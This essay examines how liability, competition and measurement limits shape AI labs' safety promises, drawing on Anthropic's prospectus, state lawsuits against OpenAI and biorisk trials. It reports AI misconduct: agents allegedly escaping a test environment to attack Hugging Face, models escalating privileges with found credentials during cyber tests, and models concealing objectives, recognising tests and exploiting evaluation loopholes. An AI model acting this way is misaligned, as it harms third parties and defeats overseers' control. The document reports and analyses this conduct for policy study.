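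In a related criminal case, prosecutors charged Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, over a vaguer statement, issued after the explosion, that the company did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with all regulations at all times. In 2015 the jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Criminal charges require stronger proof than civil claims, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

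The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded the same month, and BP's investors sued. BP had described a new safety management system, and investors alleged that it had not made clear that the system excluded contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed many of their claims but let some about the system's reach continue. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that people who had bought shares before the explosion could not sue as a single class, because their method of calculating losses wrongly assumed that none of them would have bought if they had known the true risk.

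The most exact statement BP made to investors also cost it the most money. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP said the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels a day, while its internal data suggested the leak could be between 62,000 and 146,000. BP paid $525 million to settle the SEC's case over the 5,000-barrel figure.

A commitment is testable if evidence could show it to be false, and judges in these cases asked a similar question about the statements before them. Accident records can contradict a stated injury rate, and the list of rigs can contradict a claim about where a safety system applies. No record that definite can contradict an assurance that a company values compliance.

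### One safety promise in two versions

Northlake made a vague promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" and an exact promise that, before release, a filter would block at least 990 of 1,000 agreed harmful requests. Suppose the filter blocks only 940, but Northlake releases the model anyway and announces that it "followed its safety policy". Someone then uses the model to injure people, and the test result leaks.

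| Claim | "Appropriate safeguards" | "At least 990 of 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Northlake would probably argue puffery and win, unless it knew its safeguards did not work | The announcement was false; investors must still prove intent and a loss |
| Misleading prospectus | Northlake could call the statement an opinion | If the prospectus repeated the announcement, it was untrue, and intent is irrelevant |
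| Consumer deception | The FTC must show what customers took "appropriate" to mean | The FTC can compare 940 with 990 |
| Negligence | The victims need experts to establish what reasonable care required | The victims can also cite 990 as the level Northlake thought necessary |

The exact version is worse for Northlake in every row, but mostly because of the false announcement. If Northlake had admitted on release day that its filter blocked only 940 requests, it would still have broken its promise, but people who bought its shares or products afterward would find it hard to claim that it had deceived them. The admission would do little to protect Northlake from a negligence claim, because the victims never relied on the announcement and could use the admission to show that Northlake knew its filter fell short.

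The number might also help Northlake. If the filter had really blocked 995 requests, the company could show a jury a published standard and a test it had passed. It would have little proof that its safeguards were "appropriate" beyond its own opinion and that of its hired experts.

### Promises about the future

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for predictions and plans. In a private lawsuit, a listed company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the company gave no meaningful warnings, investors can win only if they prove that it knew the statement was false.

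A publicly traded lab could use this protection for "we will apply this filter to all future models", but not for "our filter blocks 990 requests", which describes the present. Some sentences combine a forecast with a claim about the present, and in *In re Quality Systems* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the forecast does not protect the claim if it is false. The Act also does not stop the SEC, the FTC or a state from bringing cases.

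The Act does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, so companies face the strict liability of Section 11 without that protection. They can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a hopeful statement from being misleading. In a well-known case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, the prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also warned in detail about why it might not. A federal appeals court dismissed the bondholders' case in 1993, but stressed that warnings must fit the particular risk and that boilerplate is not enough.

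A company about to sell shares therefore has good legal reasons to describe dangers in detail, even if its promises are brief.

### How Anthropic's prospectus describes its safety policy

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's risk section, according to a chart published with *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

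The promises in the filing are more general than the warnings. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. Such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. An investor would struggle to prove that Anthropic had struck the wrong balance.

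The filing also covers the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Anthropic told investors that it would link safety evaluations to capability thresholds and regularly publish risk reports.

In an early-2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. In the prospectus, as quoted by Mills, Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The policy was meant to prevent this situation. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also says such a gap could make safety incidents, regulatory action and damage to its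 reputation more likely.

The two statements are compatible, since a company can promise to stop at a danger point and also warn that it might fail to. But if its safeguards fell behind and its shares dropped, Anthropic could use the warning to argue that investors had known of the risk when they bought. The warning would not protect Anthropic if the company had falsely stated that its current models met the policy.

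*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Anthropic about measurement. The company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline". An investor who later complained that a reassuring test result had been wrong would have to explain why that warning was not enough. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A single negligence judgment could therefore matter more to a lab than any securities settlement.

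Warnings can also mislead if a company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived part of a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet. The company had discovered a software bug that exposed users' private data, then referred investors to its existing warnings about security risks. Anthropic's prospectus does disclose past incidents, Mills reports, including that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

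Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, thought the filing was still too reassuring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares may not want to advertise how much profit it would give up to keep a promise, and a vague commitment lets it avoid giving a figure. Section 11 does little to correct this pressure.

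### The cases against OpenAI and the FTC's inquiry

Government lawyers have begun to challenge the labs' public assurances, although no court has yet ruled on the allegations below. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In his press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of both misleading and endangering the public.

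The main incident was in July 2026, when, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it days later. Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company had missed or ignored earlier signs of the escape. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

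Bonta relies on several assurances that he says OpenAI gave the public. In his summary of them, they vary a good deal in how exact they are:

| Assurance, as Bonta describes it | What evidence could contradict it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used appropriate safeguards throughout development | Little, without an agreed meaning of "appropriate" |
| It monitored its models robustly | Long gaps in monitoring, though "robustly" leaves room for argument |
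| It tested under strict control and with constant oversight | Any period when nobody and nothing was watching |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models breaking out | A breakout |

None of these contains a number or a deadline, but the last two could still be proved false. OpenAI could most plausibly defend words such as "appropriate" and "robust" as puffery. It would have more trouble defending an assurance of constant oversight as mere optimism if agents did run unnoticed for days. Much will depend on OpenAI's original wording and on whether the company was describing what it was doing or what it hoped to do.

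The complaint's caption cites two California laws, but not SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes, so the caption alone doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53. The second covers public nuisances, which are conditions that unreasonably interfere with the public's rights. A nuisance claim can succeed even if OpenAI never made a misleading statement, so careful wording would be no defence.

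Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation by giving his office mostly public information and redacted messages. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but its 16 November report on the lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), included no reply.

Other states have sued over ordinary use of ChatGPT. Eight attorneys general filed cases on 14 October 2026, following Florida's in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole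 industry. "Safe" is a very general claim, so these cases could show how far a vague word protects a company when the alleged harm is severe.

The FTC is also investigating. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

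### Does liability favour vague wording?

Companies often have a simple legal reason to prefer vague promises. Hewlett-Packard and Cigna, whose promises were vague, won their cases early, while Massey and BP, whose promises were more exact, paid. Anthropic describes a version of this problem in its prospectus, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). It says that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to impose closer scrutiny or stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A company has an interest in presenting its openness as a disadvantage, but Anthropic made this statement in a document for which it is strictly liable.

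Yet vague statements have also led to large penalties when a company knew facts that undercut them. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew the plane's flight-control software posed a safety problem. The company paid $200 million in 2022 to settle without admitting or denying the findings. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times, the FTC pursued the company over a privacy policy that promised "commercially reasonable" protection of customers' data. Wyndham settled in 2015.

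Calling a statement an opinion only partly protects a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court said that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a lab that told investors "we believe our safeguards are appropriate" could be liable if it had never tested them.

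Defending a vague statement in court can take years, even when the defence succeeds. Goldman Sachs had told investors that its clients' interests "always come first", and shareholders sued in 2010 after the SEC accused the bank of misleading clients about a mortgage investment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. The shareholders lost the right to sue as a class in 2023, thirteen years after they first sued.

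Whether the law favors exact or vague wording therefore depends on the kind of statement. Vague wording usually lowers the risk of a lawsuit over a promise about future conduct. Exact wording is safer in a warning, because courts discount boilerplate. An exact statement about the present is safe if it is true and the company can prove it, but dangerous if nobody checked it. A lab that followed only its lawyers' advice might publish detailed warnings, carefully verified test results and very few firm promises, roughly as Anthropic's prospectus does.

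Vague public wording is also less useful to a company that keeps exact rules internally, because plaintiffs and regulators can demand internal documents. Bonta's case already includes the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies. A lab could avoid creating that evidence only by giving its engineers vague instructions too, which would leave them without a clear rule for when to stop a dangerous test.

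## What does a lab lose by promising to stop?

A lab gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while dangerous models are years away, but it can lose a great deal by keeping that promise once one arrives. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today stops being the best plan when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In a 1977 paper, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants to keep people from living on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this build the houses anyway.

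One remedy is to remove the option of choosing differently later, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People inside and outside Anthropic have used the same image when arguing about whether the company's safety policy was actually binding.

### When does a lab keep its promise?

Northlake, the invented lab, can show how the problem arises. All the figures here are invented too.

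In January, Northlake promises not to release any model that scores 60% or more on a biology test until its filter blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. The promise wins it customers and recruits worth $40 million. Northlake estimates a 10% chance that a model will reach 60% before the filter is ready, in which case keeping the promise would delay the release by three months and cost $300 million. The expected cost of keeping the promise is therefore $30 million, so Northlake can expect to gain $10 million by making the promise even if it intends to keep it.

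In October a model scores 63%, and the filter needs another three months. Northlake has already received the $40 million, so only future gains and losses matter now. If it cares only about money, it will keep its promise when

*p* × (*L* + *R*) > *D*

where *p* is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, *L* is the legal loss if they do, *R* is the loss of reputation, and *D* is the cost of delay. With a 50% chance of detection, a legal loss of $50 million and a reputational loss of $250 million, the expected penalty is $150 million. That is half the cost of delay, so Northlake releases the model.

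| Situation | Cost of delay | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300m | 50% | $300m | $150m | Breaks promise |
| An auditor publishes the test results | $300m | 90% | $300m | $270m | Breaks promise |
| Auditor, and a larger loss | $300m | 90% | $400m | $360m | Keeps promise |
| Auditor and larger loss, but a rival releases its model | $500m | 90% | $400m | $360m | Breaks promise |
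| Starting case, but the rival pauses too | $120m | 50% | $300m | $150m | Keeps promise |

A lab that promises to stop takes on little legal risk, because American courts rarely punish a broken promise unless the company also said something false. California's SB 53 adds a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Brittney Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this does little to deter companies as valuable as OpenAI.

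In the last two rows, the result depends on whether a rival also pauses. If the rival sells a similar model during Northlake's pause, some customers leave for good, and the delay costs $500 million. If the rival pauses too, most customers wait, and the delay costs $120 million, so even the modest penalty in the starting case is enough.

A rival also weakens the safety argument for pausing. If anyone can buy an equally dangerous model elsewhere, Northlake's delay protects few people, so even a lab that cares about more than money might go ahead. Labs make this argument themselves. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help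 from regulators. The argument is plausible, but every company that makes it also has an interest in not pausing.

A lab that promises to stop can be punished for breaking its promise, a risk that a rival avoids by promising nothing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models this asymmetry mathematically in an AI race. Before each interaction, developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement holds only if all of them accept. If one of them then acts unsafely, the other party or an outside institution can punish it by slowing its progress. A developer that refused to agree can take the same risks without punishment, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe behaviour.

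The formula for Northlake leaves out people's wish to keep their word. In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) gave German students €4 in a cafeteria. Of those who promised to pay back at least half, 63% did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable consequences for them. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% did. Lab managers may feel the same obligation, but they also answer to investors, and they would be giving up far more than €2.

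### Pressure on the trigger

A lab can also avoid an expensive pause without openly breaking its promise, by concluding that its model has not reached the trigger.

Even a numerical trigger leaves room for judgement. Northlake's testers must decide how many attempts to give the model, which tools it may use and how to mark a half-right answer, unless the promise specifies these. Suppose three defensible set-ups produce scores of 57%, 59% and 62%. The 62% would cost the company $300 million, while either of the other scores would let it release the model at once. Managers could get a lower score accepted without lying, just by asking harder questions about the 62% than about the 57%. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than an open breach. If the chance of detection fell from 50% to 10%, the expected penalty would fall from $150 million to $30 million.

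Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's next capability thresholds concerned more serious help with weapons and more advanced automation of AI research. People generally understood that a model at those levels would need protection from state-backed hackers.

Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely. He wrote in his 2026 post about the revised policy that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public.

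He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, and similar pressure to find that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but added, "I have felt the pressure and wish we weren't in that world."

This is unusually direct testimony from someone close to the decisions, but Karnofsky is not neutral. He was defending a looser policy, which gave him a reason to stress the pressure. He also works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, which gave him a reason to believe that the pressure had done no harm. People may not notice how much the consequences of an unwelcome answer affect their judgement, so his sincere belief that the calls were reasonable isn't enough to show that they were.

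Karnofsky concluded that a company can assess risk more honestly if a bad finding doesn't automatically trigger severe consequences. He has a point, but a lab that loses nothing by reporting a high risk also has less reason to reduce it. Having an outside tester judge the risk would address the pressure to understate it more directly, because the tester would not be harmed by a delay.

### Do people punish broken promises?

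Most of Northlake's penalty is reputational, so the model depends on whether people judge a broken promise more harshly than no promise. The psychologist Jillian Jordan and her colleagues studied a closely related question in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). Their participants read about people who condemned behaviour they secretly engaged in.

Participants found condemning bad behaviour a more convincing sign of good character than claiming to behave well. They also disliked hypocrites more than plain liars. They had a lower opinion of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who had falsely denied doing it. But they were much more forgiving if the character condemned the behaviour and admitted to doing it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, they judged these "honest hypocrites"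 no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet.

If people react to companies in the same way, a lab that says no responsible developer would release an unprotected model will earn a lot of credit, but will provoke a lot of anger if it then releases one. A lab that says in advance it may fall short of its own standard should avoid much of that anger. But the experiments were about individuals and moral criticism, so they are only indirect evidence about corporate promises.

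Research on politicians suggests that the penalty for breaking a promise also depends on the audience. The political scientist Tabitha Bonilla ran two survey experiments, on immigration and human trafficking, for *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*. Respondents distinguished kept promises from broken ones only when the politician belonged to their own party. They considered promise-keeping when asked about accountability, but not when asked whether they approved of the politician. By analogy, a lab that breaks its word might mainly disappoint its admirers and hardly change the views of people who already distrusted it.

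For companies, the best comparison may be climate targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 disappeared. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. They found no significant reaction in the failed firms' share prices, press coverage or environmental scores, although press coverage and scores had improved significantly when firms announced their targets.

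AI labs are less likely to break a promise unnoticed, because there are few of them and many people watch them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to their safety policies and apparent violations. But for a breach to hurt a lab, outsiders also have to care enough to stop buying its product or working there.

People often reward a promise without studying it, which benefits those who make vague ones. *Would you pay up for climate pledges?* describes a 2025 study by Battocletti and colleagues in which participants could buy a gift card to help a friend get a smartwatch. They would pay about $7 more on a $25 card if the watch came with a climate pledge. It made no difference whether the pledge was "carbon neutral" or "net zero", which mean different things. When the researchers explained the terms, a gap appeared, but it was not statistically significant.

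Northlake could use these figures to choose its wording. It already knows that it would break the exact promise, which earns $40 million and carries a 10% chance of a $150 million expected penalty, leaving $25 million. Suppose a promise of "appropriate safeguards" earns $30 million, but outsiders have a 5% chance of proving a breach. The expected penalty falls to $15 million, with the same 10% chance of facing it, so the vague promise leaves Northlake with $28.5 million, or $3.5 million more than the exact one.

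### What can a lab gain from an exact promise?

If the exact promise earned $50 million of credit instead of $40 million, Northlake would prefer it to the vague one. Labs have several reasons to think that firm promises are worth making.

Promising to stop may help a lab win customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that his company's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. Amodei has a commercial interest in saying this, and a general reputation for caution might reassure buyers just as well as a precise threshold. But a published test result is more useful than a slogan to a large customer that must justify its choice of supplier.

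A lab that stopped might also gain public trust. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. A pause would increase trust in AI companies, according to 51% of respondents, including 18% who said it would increase their trust a lot. Among opponents of a pause, 31% said it would increase their trust. But 40% of all respondents said it would be a major problem if a pause cost the United States its technological or military dominance. The online sample was not random. Respondents were also asked about a pause in AI development in general, so they might respond differently to one lab stopping alone.

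Promises can also attract staff. When Anthropic changed its policy, one critic said that people had made career decisions based on the old one. Karnofsky thought such claims were probably partly true but said he had seen few specific examples. A lab that recruits people with a promise has to consider how many would leave if it broke that promise, so the damage to its reputation could hurt it much more than a drop in sales would.

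There is better evidence that promises get safety work done. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted this in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies. He thought even preliminary policies reduced risk by creating urgency around protective measures and making a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready.

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Filters against weapons-related jailbreaks needed work from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. The public goal gave staff a reason to cooperate and a way to escalate disagreements. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same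 protection without this policy or a very similar one, though he is unsure that the result justified all the effort.

Karnofsky says the same pressure created less urgency when the goal was to resist state-backed hackers, which felt "daunting and abstract". He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster if he were trying to beat his personal best than if he were trying to set a world record. An exact promise therefore seems to work best when a lab can keep it with serious effort, and some of the safeguards that matter most may not meet that condition.

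A lab's rivals can copy its promise. By September 2024, a year after Anthropic published its policy, three leading labs had relatively detailed frameworks and sixteen companies had said they would produce similar ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). California and New York later required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. This influence could eventually reduce what a lab loses by pausing, if its rivals must pause too. So far, though, frameworks have spread much further than any firm duty to stop.

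### Was the promise to pause ever unconditional?

The argument over Anthropic's policy centers on escape clauses and amendment rights, two ways a company can get out of a promise. Outsiders can at least ask whether an escape clause's condition has been met, but an amendment right lets the company rewrite the promise for any reason, so they have no condition to check.

Karnofsky says he never intended careful companies to slow down while others raced ahead. He points to the escape clauses in his own primer and METR's proposal, and says he saw the policies as a route to regulation. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out of its commitments.

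He also thinks an unconditional promise would have been unwise. The value of a pause depends on the evidence of danger and the political mood, and he doubts anyone can write down the right conditions years ahead. He expects that if Anthropic stopped while the evidence was ambiguous, it would look alarmist and its competitors would raise money and recruit more easily. A lab near the front of the race may also be more persuasive when it asks governments to slow everyone down. He still believes pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not want a company to commit to it in advance.

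Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, remembers the promise differently. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold the company to it. He argues that if the promise had depended on what other labs did, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy.

Habryka's deeper objection is to Anthropic's right to amend the policy. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". A pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time, and the policy did not mention that condition. He thinks the company should have presented the document as a description of its current intentions, published for transparency.

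Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the old policy had stated very clearly when the company would pause, and that changing the policy later was a separate matter. Both men can be right, because the policy could be precise about when to pause but only weakly binding if Anthropic was free to change it.

Karnofsky objects that "any time" exaggerates how easy the change was, since he began pushing for it in February 2025 and needed about a year. That did slow the change, but all of the resistance came from inside the company. By contrast, under the rule invented for Northlake, changes would take effect after six months and never apply to a model already in training. If the filter needs three more months, Northlake could finish it before any amendment took effect, so rewriting the promise would not let the lab avoid the delay.

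Climate targets suggest that outsiders are right to be suspicious when a lab reserves the right to amend its commitments. The University of St.Gallen (2026) reported research in which 74% of companies' emissions targets were inconsistent from year to year. Companies with inconsistent targets had a 30% chance of meeting them, compared with 86% for those whose targets stayed the same. Companies commonly changed a target without explanation, often shortly before the deadline. A company that is already failing has more reason to change its target, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing a target causes failure, but outsiders should be wary of late amendments for the same reason.

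Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht warned in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training a leading model costs so much, they argued, that a lab depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who would hesitate to fund a model the lab might refuse to release. Even a lab founded out of concern for safety would therefore have to act like any other profit-seeking company. They also doubted that public pressure would help, because Meta had not published a policy at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it. They concluded that safety advocates should spend much less effort on companies' policies and more on legislation.

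One reader replied that they had underestimated how much a company harms itself by abandoning a promise. It risks looking hypocritical, may face claims that it misled investors, and has to dismantle the teams and procedures it built around the old rules.

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause nineteen months after the prediction. Hermle and Leicht were right about the outcome, but "easily" fits poorly with a year of internal debate, and the policy had by then produced safeguards that Karnofsky thinks would not otherwise exist. The outcome also doesn't show that they were right about the cause. Anthropic might have dropped the pledge because it threatened profits, or because its leaders had honestly concluded that pausing unilaterally would not make anyone safer. Seeing whether a lab kept such a promise while every rival was also pausing would help to distinguish the two explanations, but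 no leading lab has yet been in that position.

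## How much of the vagueness comes from the difficulty of measuring AI risk?

Lawsuits, rivals and lost revenue give labs reasons to want vague wording. But even a lab that wanted to be exact would struggle, because nobody can yet measure how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe. If a drafter guesses at a limit on dangerous capabilities and sets it too high, the lab can release a dangerous model and truthfully say that it stayed under the limit. If the limit is too low, the lab holds back a useful model unnecessarily. On this view, a drafter who writes "significantly" is being honest about how little they know.

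Anthropic attributes its own vague wording to the difficulty of measuring risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry therefore ask developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe. The company admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

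### From a feared harm to a pass mark

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons shows how much a lab leaves out when it tries to make a danger measurable. People fear an attack that kills a great many people, but a lab can't wait for one to happen, so it bases its threshold on a capability instead. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. This already leaves out how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how well health authorities would contain an outbreak.

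Nobody can safely test directly whether an AI model helps people acquire a biological weapon, so Anthropic tested whether it helps them plan to acquire one. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft such a plan. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that Deloitte graded the plans. A written plan is weak evidence of whether its author could get the materials, handle them in a laboratory and keep working for months.

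The last step was to choose a pass mark. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives the mark as 2.8 times the score of the internet-only group. That group averaged 25%, so the group with Claude needed 70%. The group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. But Anthropic reported the result as 63% ± 13 points, a range that includes 70%, and its table does not define the ±.

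The ratio also depends on how the group without AI scored. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Claude Opus 4's ratio would have been exactly at the pass mark. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much. The mark is a poor indicator of whether a plan would work, since everyone in the trial made critical errors.

More careful wording solves only part of this problem. Anthropic's policy has a second, much more specific threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It describes a team with millions of dollars and expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have, causing damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also measures the team's abilities against what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline stays fixed as better models become normal.

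These details reduce arguments about what the threshold means, but a lab still needs a way to tell whether a model has reached it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the human evaluations behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts.

### Why is danger easier to rule out than to establish?

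Building a biological weapon takes many skills, and a weakness in any essential one can stop the project. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, but one that answers them all might still give bad advice when an experiment fails. An easy test can therefore rule out the danger but cannot confirm it.

Anthropic used two thresholds when it tested its Claude 4 models on long virology tasks. On each test, a score below 50% ruled out the need for stricter safeguards, a score above 80% suggested they were needed, and a score in between meant Anthropic needed more evidence. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on another. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the thresholds.

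Easy tests lose their value once models pass them. Human experts averaged 22.1% on one virology test, and Anthropic considered it saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher. The company did not know what score should count as a pass on another set of questions, about creative biology.

A low score is also reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

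### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its description of the stricter measures for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary and provisional action". The uncertainty was a bigger problem when Anthropic wanted others to act. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and rival labs to adopt safeguards too, but its case was weak when it wasn't sure a threshold had been crossed.

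Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, because they test whether AI helps people do the work. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, which suggested that a lack of hands-on experience might be less of an obstacle than many experts had thought.

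The company then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which funded it with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

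Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

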